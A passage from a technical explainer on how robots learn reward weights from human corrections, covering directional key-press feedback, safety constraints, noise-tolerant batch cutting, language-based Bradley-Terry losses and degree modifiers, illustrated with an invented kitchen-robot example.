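corrections to reduce the volume to that of a cube with sides of 2ε. A simulated pendulum with four weights had a limit of 55 corrections, and a simulated two-joint arm with five weights had a limit of 83. In both cases, the estimates converged to the true weights when a program supplied correct directions. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. With ten weights and the pendulum's R and ε, it would be 372.

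One weakness of the bound is that it can't hold for two weights, where each cut would have to leave at most half of the area. A first cut along the diagonal of a square box leaves a triangle. The centre of the largest ellipse in a triangle is its centroid, and a cut through the centroid parallel to one side can leave five ninths of the triangle's area. This counterexample doesn't extend to the four or more weights that Jin and colleagues used.

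Second, a set with a small volume can still be long. In two dimensions, a strip 5 units long and 0.008 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.2, but weight vectors at its opposite ends are 5 units apart. If a user's corrections all concern the same trade-off, the robot may estimate that trade-off precisely and the others poorly.

A cut through the centre of gravity leaves at most about 63 per cent of the set's volume, however many weights there are, but this centre is hard to compute. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set is easy to compute, but it moves if the designer changes a feature's units, for instance from metres to centimetres.

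### Testing the algorithm with people

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from an engineering college, five of whom had no background in robotics or related fields. In one of two computer games, they taught a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, they taught a quadrotor drone to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate.

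Each person played ten rounds of each game, five with the new algorithm and five with an older method. The older method also used the size of each correction, which it measured by how long the person held the key. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which method was running. A round failed if the arm had not succeeded after 20 corrections, or the quadrotor after 15.

| Game | Measure | Direction only | Direction and size |
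|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Successful rounds | 97.7% | 80.0% |
| Robot arm | Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Robot arm | Early rounds lost per person | 0 | 0.82 |
| Quadrotor | Successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor | Corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | Early rounds lost per person | 0 | 0.24 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The drop in the number of corrections is the most convincing result, because it is large and appears in both games. The gap in success rates is smaller, and part of it may come from the older method's interface, since holding a key for the right length of time is an unusual way to express how far a robot should move.

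A round ended when the robot completed its task, whether or not it had learned the weights. In one robot-arm round that Jin and colleagues describe, the robot succeeded after three corrections, but two of its five weights were still at their starting values. In the pendulum simulation, the motion matched the desired one after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20. A robot can therefore complete one task after three or four corrections and still have weights that would produce the wrong motion in another.

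They also tried the method on a real quadrotor with one newcomer, who had practised on the simulated game. The quadrotor flew through the gate on its fourth attempt, after three corrections. An emergency stop cut the third attempt short, but the person had already pressed a key, so the algorithm could still use that correction.

### From key presses to phrases

Jin and colleagues gave "go left" as an example of a directional correction, although nobody in these experiments spoke to the robot. For a mobile robot, this phrase would be easy to translate because "left" names a change in the robot's inputs. The robot could then calculate how that change affects every feature, including those the speaker never mentioned.

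"Slower" is harder to translate, because it names a feature without specifying how the inputs should change. The kitchen robot could slow down for the whole trip or only beside the table, and these changes would affect its other features differently. It could compute d from the smallest change in the inputs that reduces speed, but it would then be guessing which slower trip the speaker meant, and a wrong guess would put the cut at the wrong angle.

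The method for choosing the next estimate carries over unchanged, because it works for any set bounded by planes. A designer could also include the fixed goal term in a reward that the robot learns from speech. The convergence bound carries over only if each phrase produces a cut through the current estimate. Under the sign reading of one-feature phrases, the plane for "slower" never moves, so repeating the phrase doesn't shrink the set any further.

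Timing is also a difficulty. A key press marks when the motion needed correcting, and the algorithm uses that time to calculate d. Someone who says "slower" during the trip speaks slightly late, and if they say it after the trip, the algorithm has no such time to use.

### When the box does not contain the true weights

The initial box that the designer chooses might not contain the user's weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a test for this problem in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. Their robots used model predictive control (MPC), planning a short way ahead, taking one step and then planning again. The designer supplied the goal, and the robots learned a safety constraint, a weighted sum of features that must not rise above zero. One feature's weight was fixed at 1 to set the scale.

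Xie and colleagues call the set of weight vectors that are still possible the hypothesis space. Each correction cuts this space twice, based on two assumptions. The first is that the correction improves a score that combines task progress with a penalty for getting close to the safety boundary. The second is that people correct a robot before it does something unsafe, so the robot's plan at that moment must still satisfy the true constraint. Both assumptions give linear inequalities, and the first cut again passes through the current estimate.

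The algorithm looks for any vector in a small region of acceptable weights. If the box contains that region, the number of corrections needed is bounded. If the box and the region don't overlap, the remaining set shrinks towards the edge of the box. The test for this is whether the robot's estimate is very close to an edge once it has used up its allowance of corrections. In a pendulum simulation, Xie and colleagues set the upper limit of both weights to 0.8 when the true weights were 0.6 and 1. The estimate drifted towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

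A kitchen robot could use this test with spoken corrections that follow the shift reading. If its designer had assumed that no user's weight on distance could exceed 0.5, repeated requests to go farther from the table would push the estimate up against that limit. The test can raise a false alarm when the true weights lie just inside the box. The proof also assumes that acceptable weights exist, whether inside or outside the box. If the robot has no feature for what the user cares about, such weights may not exist, and the user's corrections could look inconsistent instead of pushing the estimate towards an edge.

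In a study with 15 participants, 89.3 per cent of trials succeeded in each of two simulated games, with averages of 15.7 and 16.5 corrections per successful trial. The same people then taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections. These studies didn't compare the method with others, so they show that people can teach robots this way but not that it is better.

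In the drone game, all the targets were above the gate the drone had to fly through, so participants mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expected the drone to fail if it had to reach a target below the gate.

### One wrong correction

Wrong corrections were the main reason for failed trials in these studies. In one drone trial, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not correct the drone's motion afterwards.

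In the invented kitchen example, suppose the owner says "slower" but the robot hears "faster". Under the sign reading, the robot discards the left half of the clock face, which contains her true weights. When she then says "farther from the table", it keeps the quarter from twelve to three. Every remaining vector has the wrong sign for speed, but the robot doesn't detect the error because the set isn't empty. If she says "slower" again and the robot hears her correctly, no vectors are left. The robot can then detect that something went wrong, but it can't identify which remark it misheard.

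Averaging several corrections before each cut, as both Jin and colleagues and the safety study did, makes a wrong cut less likely but doesn't undo one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues later studied learning rewards from choices between pairs of trajectories. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) proved that with strict cuts, a single false answer removes the true reward from every later set. Their algorithm instead collects answers in batches and gives each candidate reward one vote for every answer it agrees with. If a batch has N answers and the designer expects at most a fraction γ of them to be false, the algorithm keeps every candidate with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down. With three answers and γ = 1/3, a candidate needs two votes.

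The same rule works for corrections. Suppose the kitchen robot receives "slower", "farther" and a misheard "faster" in one batch. Strict cuts would leave no candidates. If the robot allows one error, the upper-left quarter of the clock face survives with two votes ("slower" and "farther"), and so does the upper-right quarter ("farther" and "faster"). The true weights are still among the candidates, but the robot has learned only that the owner likes distance. If the batch also contains a second "slower" and the robot still allows one error, a candidate needs three votes out of four, and only the upper-left quarter has them. A repeated correction adds no information under strict cuts, but here it lets the robot rule out the upper-right quarter.

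The true weights are sure to be kept only if no batch contains more errors than the designer allowed for. Xie and colleagues tested the method with simulated people whose answers they flipped at random. In a simulated walking task, a robot with the true reward scored 473. With no false answers, tolerant cutting scored 459 and a standard preference-learning method scored 444. With 30 per cent false answers, they scored 417 and 277. In a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the standard method did slightly better than tolerant cutting when all answers were correct (143 to 138), but much worse with 30 per cent false answers (43 to 111).

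In these comparisons, γ was set to the true error rate, which a designer wouldn't normally know. In a separate test on the walking task with 20 per cent false answers, setting γ to 30 per cent made little difference, while setting it to 0 lowered performance considerably. Overestimating the error rate therefore seems safer than underestimating it, although users will probably have to answer more questions because each batch removes less of the set.

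Random flips are also the easiest errors to outweigh with more corrections. But if a phrase list has the wrong sign for "farther", each use of the word adds more evidence against the owner's true weights.

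## Updating the weights when corrections are noisy

With hard cuts, a single mistaken correction can rule out the true weights. Yang and colleagues instead modeled every correction as a noisy choice between two trajectories, which let them use the Bradley–Terry model.

The user has watched only one trajectory, so the robot has to construct a second one for comparison. It adds ψ, the vector of the phrase, to φ, the vector of the trajectory it showed. If the user says "slower", φ + ψ represents an imagined trajectory that is slower but otherwise the same, and the robot assumes that the user prefers it. The robot doesn't check whether it could carry out this trajectory or whether a full step slower would be too slow.

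If r is the learned reward, the probability that the user prefers the imagined trajectory is sigmoid(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)). Yang and colleagues used a neural network for r. With a linear reward, r(φ) = w·φ, the difference simplifies:

w·(φ + ψ) − w·φ = w·ψ.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability, which Yang and colleagues call the explicit loss:

L = −log sigmoid(w·ψ).

This is a soft version of the sign reading, in which weights on the wrong side of the plane fit the correction worse the farther they are from it. A hard version would rule out the guest's weights, (−0.3, 0.95), because she dislikes speed but says "faster" to a robot that is too slow even for her. The soft version gives her remark a probability of sigmoid(−0.3), or 0.43, under those weights, so one "faster" is only weak evidence against them. But if she says it after every trip, the evidence against them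 accumulates.

The formula no longer contains the current trajectory, so "slower" has the same effect on the weights after a reckless trip as after a cautious one, even though it is much less surprising after the reckless trip. (With a neural network, the terms don't cancel in general, so the effect can depend on the trajectory.) QuickLAP (Abi Nader et al.) makes the opposite assumption, that words express a shift relative to the robot's current weights and carry no direct information about the weights' absolute values.

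### Saying "slower" twice

A learner can reduce the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the explicit loss, one step is

w ← w + η(1 − sigmoid(w·ψ))ψ,

where η is the learning rate. The factor in brackets is the probability that the current weights gave to the opposite preference, so an expected remark moves the weights less than a surprising one.

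Suppose the invented kitchen robot starts with no preferences, w = (0, 0), and a learning rate of 1. The owner says "slower", which is (−1, 0). The dot product is 0 and the sigmoid is 0.5, so the weight on speed becomes −0.5. When she says "slower" again, the dot product is 0.5 and the sigmoid is 0.62, so the weight moves by another 0.38 to about −0.88. A third "slower" would take it to −1.17. If the robot misheard the third remark as "faster", the weight would instead move back by 0.71 to −0.17. This would undo most of what the robot had learned, but the next "slower" would start to repair it.

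The steps get smaller, but the weight never settles, because a more negative weight always fits "slower" slightly better. With one step per remark, the weight is about −4.6 after 100 repetitions and −6.9 after 1,000. Neural networks usually train on the same examples many times, and 1,000 steps on a single "slower" also give −6.9. The size of the weight then reflects how long the robot trained rather than how much the owner said.

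This is a known property of the Bradley–Terry model. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a preference probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses the model to rank candidates from pairwise comparisons, and cites a 1957 paper by Ford for the problem with perfectly consistent rankings.

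The direction of the weights is more stable than their length. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when some weight vector satisfies every example, gradient descent on this type of loss converges in direction, though very slowly. It converges to the maximum-margin direction, which satisfies the tightest constraint by as much as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights late in training as growing in length while rotating slowly towards this direction. For an owner who has said only "slower" and "farther", the limit is (−0.71, 0.71), or half past ten on the clock face, however often she has said each phrase.

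The growth in the weights does not harm planning, but it makes the probabilities too extreme. At a speed weight of −6.9, the model assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the owner preferring to go slower, even if she has said so only once.

### Ways to stop the growth

Inconsistent remarks are enough to limit the weights, but a robot can't rely on its users to be inconsistent. If the robot hears "slower" three times and "faster" once, the explicit loss is lowest at a speed weight of −1.10, where the model gives "slower" a probability of three quarters.

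A common remedy is to penalise the squared length of the weights, which amounts to a prior belief that they are small. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* uses such a penalty and reports that results got worse when it was too strong but hardly changed once it was weak enough. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) achieves a similar effect by penalising the learned distribution for moving away from a prior one, and proves that the best fit is then finite. The loss that Yang and colleagues give for their reward network has no such term.

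In the kitchen example, adding half the squared length of w to the total loss puts the speed weight at −0.40 after one "slower", −0.67 after two and −1.63 after ten. Ten "slower"s and one "farther" give the weights (−1.63, 0.40), so the robot infers that speed matters to the owner about four times as much as distance. This is reasonable under the model, which assumes that someone who cared little about speed would sometimes have said "faster" by mistake. But the owner may have said "slower" ten times because the robot was still going too fast.

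A designer can also fix the length of the weight vector at one and keep a probability for every position on the clock face. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* gives the general rule for choices between trajectories, which is to multiply the prior probability of each weight vector by the probability that a user with those weights would have given each answer. For "slower", the multiplier is 0.73 at nine o'clock, 0.50 at twelve and 0.27 at three. If all positions were equally likely at the start, nine o'clock is 2.7 times as likely as three after one "slower" and 7.4 times as likely after two.

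If the robot mishears the second remark as "faster", the combined multipliers for the two remarks are 0.20 at nine o'clock, 0.25 at twelve and 0.20 at three. The robot's beliefs are then almost the same as before the two remarks, with a slight shift towards users who don't care about speed.

### The phrases a speaker passes over

The explicit loss still compares the imagined trajectory only with the one the robot showed. Yang and colleagues argued that a remark contains more information than this comparison uses. A user who asks the robot to move farther from the stove could have commented on its speed or height instead, so they probably value the change in distance more than a change in either of those.

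To use this, the robot imagines a second trajectory, φ + ψ′, where ψ′ is the vector of a phrase that the user did not choose. It assumes that the user prefers φ + ψ to φ + ψ′. With a linear reward, the current trajectory cancels again, and the hard form of the assumption is

w·(ψ − ψ′) > 0.

Yang and colleagues call the soft form the implicit loss. They average −log sigmoid(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′)) over k phrases sampled from a stored list, then add the result to the explicit loss.

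Suppose a new user of the kitchen robot wants it both slower and farther from the table, which puts her weights in the 90 degrees between nine o'clock and twelve. She says "slower" when she could have said "farther". The difference between the two phrases is (−1, 0) − (0, 1) = (−1, −1), so the inequality holds only if her dislike of speed is stronger than her liking for distance. That leaves the 45 degrees between nine o'clock and half past ten, so the robot learns about the ratio between her two weights even though each phrase mentions only one feature.

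The same reasoning applies before the robot has learned any signs. Choosing "slower" over "faster", "farther" and "closer" leaves the quarter of the circle between half past seven and half past ten, while the explicit inequality leaves half the circle. The comparison with "faster" has the difference (−2, 0), so it gives the same constraint as the sign reading. The implicit loss therefore already includes the sign constraint from the explicit loss if the opposite phrase is among the alternatives.

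The update depends on which alternatives the robot samples. A paraphrase such as "more slowly" has almost the same vector as "slower", so ψ − ψ′ is close to zero and the comparison barely changes the weights. If "farther" is the only alternative, one gradient step from zero at a rate of 1 adds (−0.5, −0.5) to the weights, which lowers the weight on distance for a user who wants more distance. Sampling "closer" as well cancels the change to the distance weight. A large random sample should contain both about equally often, but a small one may not.

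The ratio also depends on units that the user has never seen. The owner's weights of −0.6 and 0.8 apply to steps of 10 centimetres per second and 10 centimetres, and with these weights the implicit loss predicts that she will ask for distance first. If the designer had measured speed in steps of 20 centimetres per second, her speed weight would be −1.2 and the prediction would be "slower", even though her preferences were the same. Yang and colleagues' training pulls all phrase vectors towards the same length, so the comparison is always between one learned unit of each quality, and people may not compare their complaints in those units.

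### Do people mention what matters most?

Bıyık's overview also claims that a user's choice of what to comment on is evidence of their preferences. His example is a robot that cuts künefe, a syrup-soaked dessert. The user asks for larger slices and doesn't mention the syrup. Slice size may matter more to this user, or the amount of syrup may already have been right.

On the disc of possible trips, the owner's favourite has the features (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose the robot shows her (0.6, 0.8), which is far too fast but the right distance from the table. She says "slower" because speed is the only thing wrong. The implicit loss treats this as evidence that she cares more about speed than about distance, which is false. Under her true weights, the probability of choosing "slower" over "farther" is 0.45, so one such correction does little damage, but the damage would add up if the robot always kept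 the right distance and went too fast, because she would make the same correction many times.

People may also mention what is salient or easy to put into words. Saying "slower" is easy, but a complaint about how the robot's wrist turns near the end of a movement is harder to phrase, so a user might leave it out even if the wrist bothers them more than the speed. The implicit loss would then lower the estimated importance of the features that are hardest to describe.

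A robot can avoid some of this guesswork by asking questions. Peng, Sun and colleagues proposed asking people which features of an example they prefer, as well as which example they prefer overall. They derived a method that covers both users who say which features matter to them and users who don't. Extra questions take time, though, and part of the appeal of comparative corrections is that people offer them without being asked.

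### What the simulated speakers said

Yang and colleagues first tested reward learning in simulation, with the cube and button tasks they had used to train their phrase vectors. They created three simulated users per task, each with random weights on the hand-made features, and ran the experiment three times for each user. Their method received one remark about one trajectory per query, while the baseline received a noisy choice between two trajectories.

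They measured cross-entropy and the true reward of the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest in the test set. Cross-entropy compares the probabilities that the learned and true rewards give to choices between trajectories, so it is sensitive to the reward's scale as well as its direction. The second measure depends on the learned reward only through its ranking of the trajectories.

Cross-entropy fell faster with language feedback than with comparisons in both tasks, and the chosen trajectory reached the highest possible reward in fewer queries, most clearly in the button task. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports follow-up experiments with five simulated users for the cube task and three for the button task. In these, the comparison baseline's cross-entropy kept improving while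 the trajectories it picked got worse. It was apparently learning to predict typical choices at the expense of finding the best trajectory, which is what a robot needs.

To simulate a correction, the program took the difference in each feature between the user's best trajectory and the one shown, and multiplied it by the user's weight for that feature. It then picked a feature at random, with larger products more likely, and drew a suitable sentence from the list. The simulated user therefore comments on the gap to the optimum, whereas the learner assumes that the user compares steps of equal size from the current trajectory.

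This mismatch makes the results somewhat more convincing, because the learner succeeded with a speaker it had modelled wrongly. But multiplying by the weight also makes the speaker easier to learn from. When the guest, with weights (−0.3, 0.95), watches the trip (−0.8, 0.6), the gap is larger for speed (0.5) than for distance (0.35), but her weight on speed is negative, so the products are −0.15 and 0.33. The program would have her mention distance 62 per cent of the time. "Faster", which gives the wrong answer under the sign reading, becomes the less likely remark, although a real guest might well say it.

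Yang and colleagues also trained the reward with each loss alone, and using both gave better results than using either one. This shows that the implicit loss helps when speakers choose features partly by how much they matter, as the simulated speakers were programmed to do. None of them preferred easy words or noticed some features more readily than others, so the test can't show whether the loss helps with people who do.

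### Why improvement without memory can loop

Yang and colleagues' robot got stuck when it followed each remark without learning a reward, and its selection rule explains why. After each remark, the robot picks the trajectory τ′ from a fixed set that maximises

ψ·(φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ ‖φ‖),

where φ is the vector of the current trajectory and φ′ that of the candidate.

If all trajectory vectors have the same length, the denominator is constant, and so is ψ·φ. The robot then picks the trajectory with the highest ψ·φ′, whatever the current trajectory is, so "slower" always leads to the slowest trip in the set.

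In the kitchen robot example, the robot can choose any trip on the rim of the disc. The owner says "slower" and gets the slowest trip, (−1, 0), with a reward of 0.6. It passes closer to the table than she likes, so she says "farther" and gets (0, 1), with a reward of 0.8. That trip is too fast for her, so she says "slower" again and gets (−1, 0). She can alternate between these two trips forever without seeing her favourite, which lies between them and has a reward of 1.

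A robot that stores both remarks leaves the loop immediately. Starting from zero weights, it takes one gradient step on the explicit loss for each remark and reaches the weights (−0.5, 0.5). The best trip under those weights is (−0.71, 0.71), which the owner scores at 0.99.

### Ten people and a spoon

Yang and colleagues then recruited ten people to teach a real robot arm in front of a toy-sized kitchen set. The arm had to pick up a spoon hanging on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. The researchers trained the phrase and trajectory vectors on 321 recorded trajectories and kept another 32 for the study.

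In the first part, each participant started from a poor trajectory and gave at most ten remarks, and the memoryless method chose the next trajectory after each one. Responses were generally positive, but the distribution of the number of rounds people needed had two peaks. Yang and colleagues suspected that the 32 trajectories didn't include what some participants wanted. Looping could produce the same pattern, since a user who doesn't reach a satisfactory trajectory early may never reach one.

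In the second part, participants taught the robot a reward twice, once by typing remarks and once by choosing between two trajectories. Each method used 20 queries about randomly chosen trajectories, and half the participants started with each method. After every five queries, participants rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

| Measure | Typed remarks | Choices between two trajectories |
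|---|---|---|
| Found the method time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Scores for typed remarks were 23.9 per cent higher on average across the survey's attributes. The learned trajectories were also rated higher over the whole session, and this difference was statistically significant.

People spent 11.3 per cent less time on each query when they typed remarks than when they chose between two trajectories, but the time varied more from query to query. The saving is modest given that they watched only one trajectory, so thinking and typing must have taken up much of the time saved on watching. In a later overview, Bıyık describes learning from language as almost twice as fast as learning from pairwise choices. To be that much faster with 11.3 per cent saved per query, the robot would also have to learn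 from roughly 40 per cent fewer queries.

More participants approved of choices than of language corrections only for convenience, by 8 to 6. Picking one of two options takes less effort than composing a sentence, even if it takes longer. Speaking instead of typing might change this result, but nobody in the study spoke to the robot.

The ratings for typed remarks fell between the fifth and the tenth query. Yang and colleagues offered two explanations. The average after five queries may have been too high by chance, since there were only ten people and their ratings varied widely. People may also have been more lenient early on, particularly with typed remarks, where they had watched only five trajectories by then instead of ten. A third possibility is that the learned reward got worse for a while. Ratings from ten people at four points are too few to distinguish these explanations.

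The study's instructions limit what it can show about individual preferences. Yang and colleagues told participants to aim for a trajectory that picked up the spoon and avoided the pan, and left only the speed to personal preference. The weights on two of the three features therefore had the same sign for anyone who followed the instructions, so a robot could have earned decent ratings by learning the preferences everyone had been given.

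The instruction sheet also gave three sample remarks for the language method, one for each feature the researchers had used to build the training data: "move faster," "avoid the pan better," and "be more adept at picking up the spoon." If participants borrowed these phrases, the robot would have interpreted their corrections more easily, because the phrases closely matched its training data. Borrowing would also have weakened the assumption behind the implicit loss, since a phrase recalled from the instruction sheet is weak evidence of what matters most to the person.

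### Choosing the next trajectory

In these studies, the robot learned from trajectories that it had picked at random. Hirota and colleagues had it choose the trajectory from which it could expect to learn the most. The robot keeps a posterior over the weights, a probability for each weight vector given the remarks so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(w | trajectory, remark) ∝ P(remark | trajectory, w) P(w).

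The robot then picks the trajectory with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the weights. This gain equals the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the user's weights. A good trajectory is therefore one that users with different weights would correct differently, and for which each user would know what correction to give.

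To calculate this, the robot needs a model of how people choose their remarks. Hirota and colleagues assumed that the reward is linear in the trajectory vector (up to a constant) and that weight and trajectory vectors have a length of about one. As in the disc example, a user's best trajectory then has the same vector as their weights. The probability of a remark is proportional to ψ·(w − φ), which measures how well the remark points from the current trajectory towards the user's best one.

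Suppose the kitchen robot can't tell whether its user is the owner, with weights (−0.6, 0.8), or the second user, who likes speed and has weights (0.6, 0.8). It considers two trips at average speed, one as far from the table as possible, (0, 1), and one as close as possible, (0, −1). On the far trip, the owner would say "slower" with probability 0.75 and the second user would say "faster" with the same probability. Otherwise, both would say "closer", because the trip is slightly too wide for them. On the close trip, both would say "farther" with probability 0.75, and the robot would learn nothing about speed from that answer. The expected information gain is 0.75 bits for the far trip and 0.25 bits for the close one, so the robot should show the far trip.

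This calculation must leave out phrases that point away from the user's favourite, because the formula gives them negative values, which can't be probabilities. Over all four kitchen phrases, the values add up to zero.

The unit-length assumption fails if the robot can hardly vary one of the features, as with smoothness in the earlier example. The expression ψ·(w − φ) compares the user's weights with the robot's current behaviour, so it resembles the shift reading. Hirota and colleagues still trained the reward with the explicit and implicit losses, so their system uses one reading of a correction to choose questions and the other to learn from the answers.

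In simulation, choosing trajectories this way lowered cross-entropy faster than choosing them at random and led to better trajectories after fewer queries. Hirota and colleagues also tried using the posterior mean directly as the reward weights. The results varied widely from query to query and were worse than those of a neural network trained on the same kind of data. Two other methods of choosing trajectories, based on disagreement among several networks, were competitive but no better overall.

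Ten people then compared active and random choice on the spoon task, with 20 remarks for each. Survey scores were 8.31 per cent higher for active choice. Ratings of the learned trajectories were also higher, but not significantly so. Active choice had little room to help, because 20 random draws from a pool of 32 trajectories already cover about half of it. For pairwise choices, Bıyık reports that selecting questions by information gain made learning about ten times as data-efficient as the methods of the time. Active choice may help less when remarks name a feature, but the pool in this study was too small to establish that.

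Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) built a related system, MAPLE, which uses a large language model to help represent the distribution over possible preferences. MAPLE learns from both rankings of trajectories and remarks, and it considers the user's language when choosing the next question. A robot with such a system could ask for a ranking when a remark is vague, instead of relying on one phrase vector for the user's meaning.

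## How "a bit" and "much too" set the size of the update

"A bit slower" and "much slower" share the direction vector (−1, 0) but mean very different changes in speed. To tell them apart, the robot needs a number for each degree modifier and a way to use that number in its calculations. As an invented example, suppose the kitchen robot's designer assigns 0.3 to "a bit slower", 1 to plain "slower" and 2.5 to "much slower". The robot's speed steps are 10 centimetres per second, so it would slow down by 3, 10 and 25 centimetres per second respectively.

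### Four places for the number

The designer could multiply the learning rate by the number. If the robot starts with zero weights and normally uses a rate of 1, one gradient step on the explicit loss takes its speed weight to −0.15 after "a bit slower" and to −1.25 after "much slower". But if the robot also penalises half the squared length of its weights and trains until they settle, the speed weight ends at −0.40 in both cases. The learning rate affects how quickly the weights settle (or, if it is too high, whether they settle at all), but not their final values.

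The robot can also use a margin, requiring w·d ≥ m instead of w·d > 0, with a larger m for a stronger word. On the clock face, w·d is never more than 1, so a margin of 2.5 would rule out every weight vector, and the designer has to shrink the numbers. Dividing them by five gives "a bit" a margin of 0.06 and "much" a margin of 0.5. "A bit slower" then keeps 173 degrees of the circle, just under the sign reading's 180, while "much slower" keeps the 120 degrees between seven o'clock and eleven.

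The second cut rules out too much. The guest, with weights (−0.3, 0.95), dislikes speed only mildly, but she would still say "much slower" if the robot raced past her, and the margin would rule out her true weights. Her choice of modifier depends on how fast the robot was going as well as on how much she cares about speed. A margin on the shift reading, (w* − ŵ)·d ≥ m, handles this case better because a robot that races past people probably has an estimate near (1, 0), which puts her speed weight about 1.3 below the robot's estimate of it.

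The number can also set the change in the robot's next motion. Suppose the kitchen robot can make any trip on the disc from the earlier example and has just made the trip (0, 1), at average speed and as far from the table as possible. "A bit slower" means a speed of −0.3. The trip on the rim that has that speed and stays far from the table is (−0.3, 0.95). This is the best trip under the weights (−0.3, 0.95), so the robot can infer those weights from the trip. "Much slower" means a speed of −2.5, but the slowest trip on the disc has a speed of −1. If the robot inferred the weights from that trip, it would conclude that its user cares only about speed.

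This option is closest to what the speaker said, since "much slower" describes a change in speed and not a weight. However, the robot has to know which trips are possible and assume that the speaker wants to reach her favourite trip with a single correction.

Finally, the designer could treat the modifier as a measure of confidence and multiply each remark's loss by 0.3 or 2.5, so that it counts as that many ordinary remarks. With the same penalty on the weights, the speed weight ends at −0.14 after "a bit slower" and −0.78 after "much slower". But a person can be certain that they want a small change, as in "definitely a bit slower", and this method can't represent that. QuickLAP (Abi Nader and colleagues) avoids the problem by having the language model return the size of a shift and its confidence separately.

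### A stronger word can lead to a smaller weight

It seems natural to combine the change in the next motion with the Bradley–Terry model. The robot constructs a hypothetical trip k steps slower than the one it showed and assumes that the owner prefers it. If her speed weight is −s, where s is the strength of her dislike of speed, the probability that she prefers the slower trip is sigmoid(ks).

Suppose the robot's prior belief about s is a standard normal distribution, which has its peak at zero and a standard deviation of one. The most probable s after the correction is the one that maximises

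log sigmoid(ks) − s²/2,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

s = k(1 − sigmoid(ks)).

The table solves this equation for the three invented values and for a fourth, k = 10, which might stand for "enormously slower".

| Imagined step k | Most probable s | Probability of preferring the slower trip at that s | Average s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 51% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.66 |
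| 10 | 0.34 | 97% | 0.79 |

The most probable dislike of speed grows until k is about 2.4 and then shrinks, so the robot infers a weaker dislike from "enormously slower" than from "much slower".

This happens because even a weak dislike of speed is enough to explain the remark when the step is very large. Someone with a dislike of only 0.34 would gain 3.4 in reward from a trip slower by a step of 10, and the model predicts that they would prefer it 97 per cent of the time. A stronger dislike would make the remark only slightly more likely, so the prior pulls the estimate back towards zero. When the step is only 0.3, even people who dislike speed would gain little from the slower trip, so the remark is weak evidence of how they feel about speed.

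The last column shows the average of s over the robot's updated beliefs. This average keeps rising with k, so a robot that plans with it avoids the reversal. But it cannot exceed 0.80, the average of the positive half of the normal distribution. As k grows, the soft constraint turns into the hard sign reading, from which the robot learns that the owner dislikes speed but not how much.

A designer can make the same mistake by treating a strong modifier as a sign of reliability and raising the rationality coefficient β. Since β multiplies the reward difference inside the sigmoid, setting it to 10 has the same effect as assuming a step of 10. Counting the remark ten times has a different effect, because the multiplier is then outside the logarithm. The most probable s is 1.63 after ten ordinary "slower"s, but 0.34 after a single remark with an assumed step of 10.

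In Yang and colleagues' system, k corresponds to the length of the phrase vector. The penalty that pulls this length towards 1 discards information about degree, but it also keeps the reward learner out of the trap. A designer who dropped the length penalty so that strong words could have long vectors would also need to change the reward model, at least if it has a prior or a penalty on its weights.

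### What "a bit" and "too" mean

Linguists who work on degree semantics use scales to describe the meanings of words like "tall" and "fast". *Measurement scales*, a review of this research, gives the example "Anna is 3 cm taller than Zoe", which places two heights on a scale and states the distance between them. "A bit slower" has the same structure, with a vague amount in place of the 3 cm.

The size of the requested change is vague but limited. Nouwen (2024) argues in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers* that adverbs such as "a bit" and "slightly" express a degree just above the bottom of a scale, so they only work with scales that have one. A rod can be "a bit bent", because a rod with no bend marks the minimum, but "a bit straight" and "a bit wide" sound wrong. This argument draws on Kennedy and McNally (2005), who classified adjectives by whether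 their scales have a minimum, a maximum, both or neither. In a comparative correction, the minimum is no change from the last trip, so "a bit slower" is a request for a change just above zero.

Sassoon and Zevakhina describe degree modifiers as alternatives ranging from weak, such as "slightly" and "a bit", to strong, such as "completely". A listener can also reason that someone who wanted a large change would have picked a stronger modifier. "A bit slower" therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the change, though the speaker can remove the upper limit by saying "at least a bit slower".

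That makes "a bit slower" more informative than "slower". Suppose the robot on the disc has again made the trip (0, 1), has already learned that its user likes distance, and takes "a bit" to mean less than half a step. The user's favourite speed is then between −0.5 and 0, which leaves only the 30 degrees between eleven and twelve o'clock. Plain "slower" would leave the 90 degrees between nine and twelve, and "much slower", taken to mean at least half a step, would leave the 60 between nine and eleven. A lower learning rate, a smaller margin or less confidence would lose this information, because each treats "a bit slower" as weaker evidence for "slower" and doesn't rule out a strong dislike of speed.

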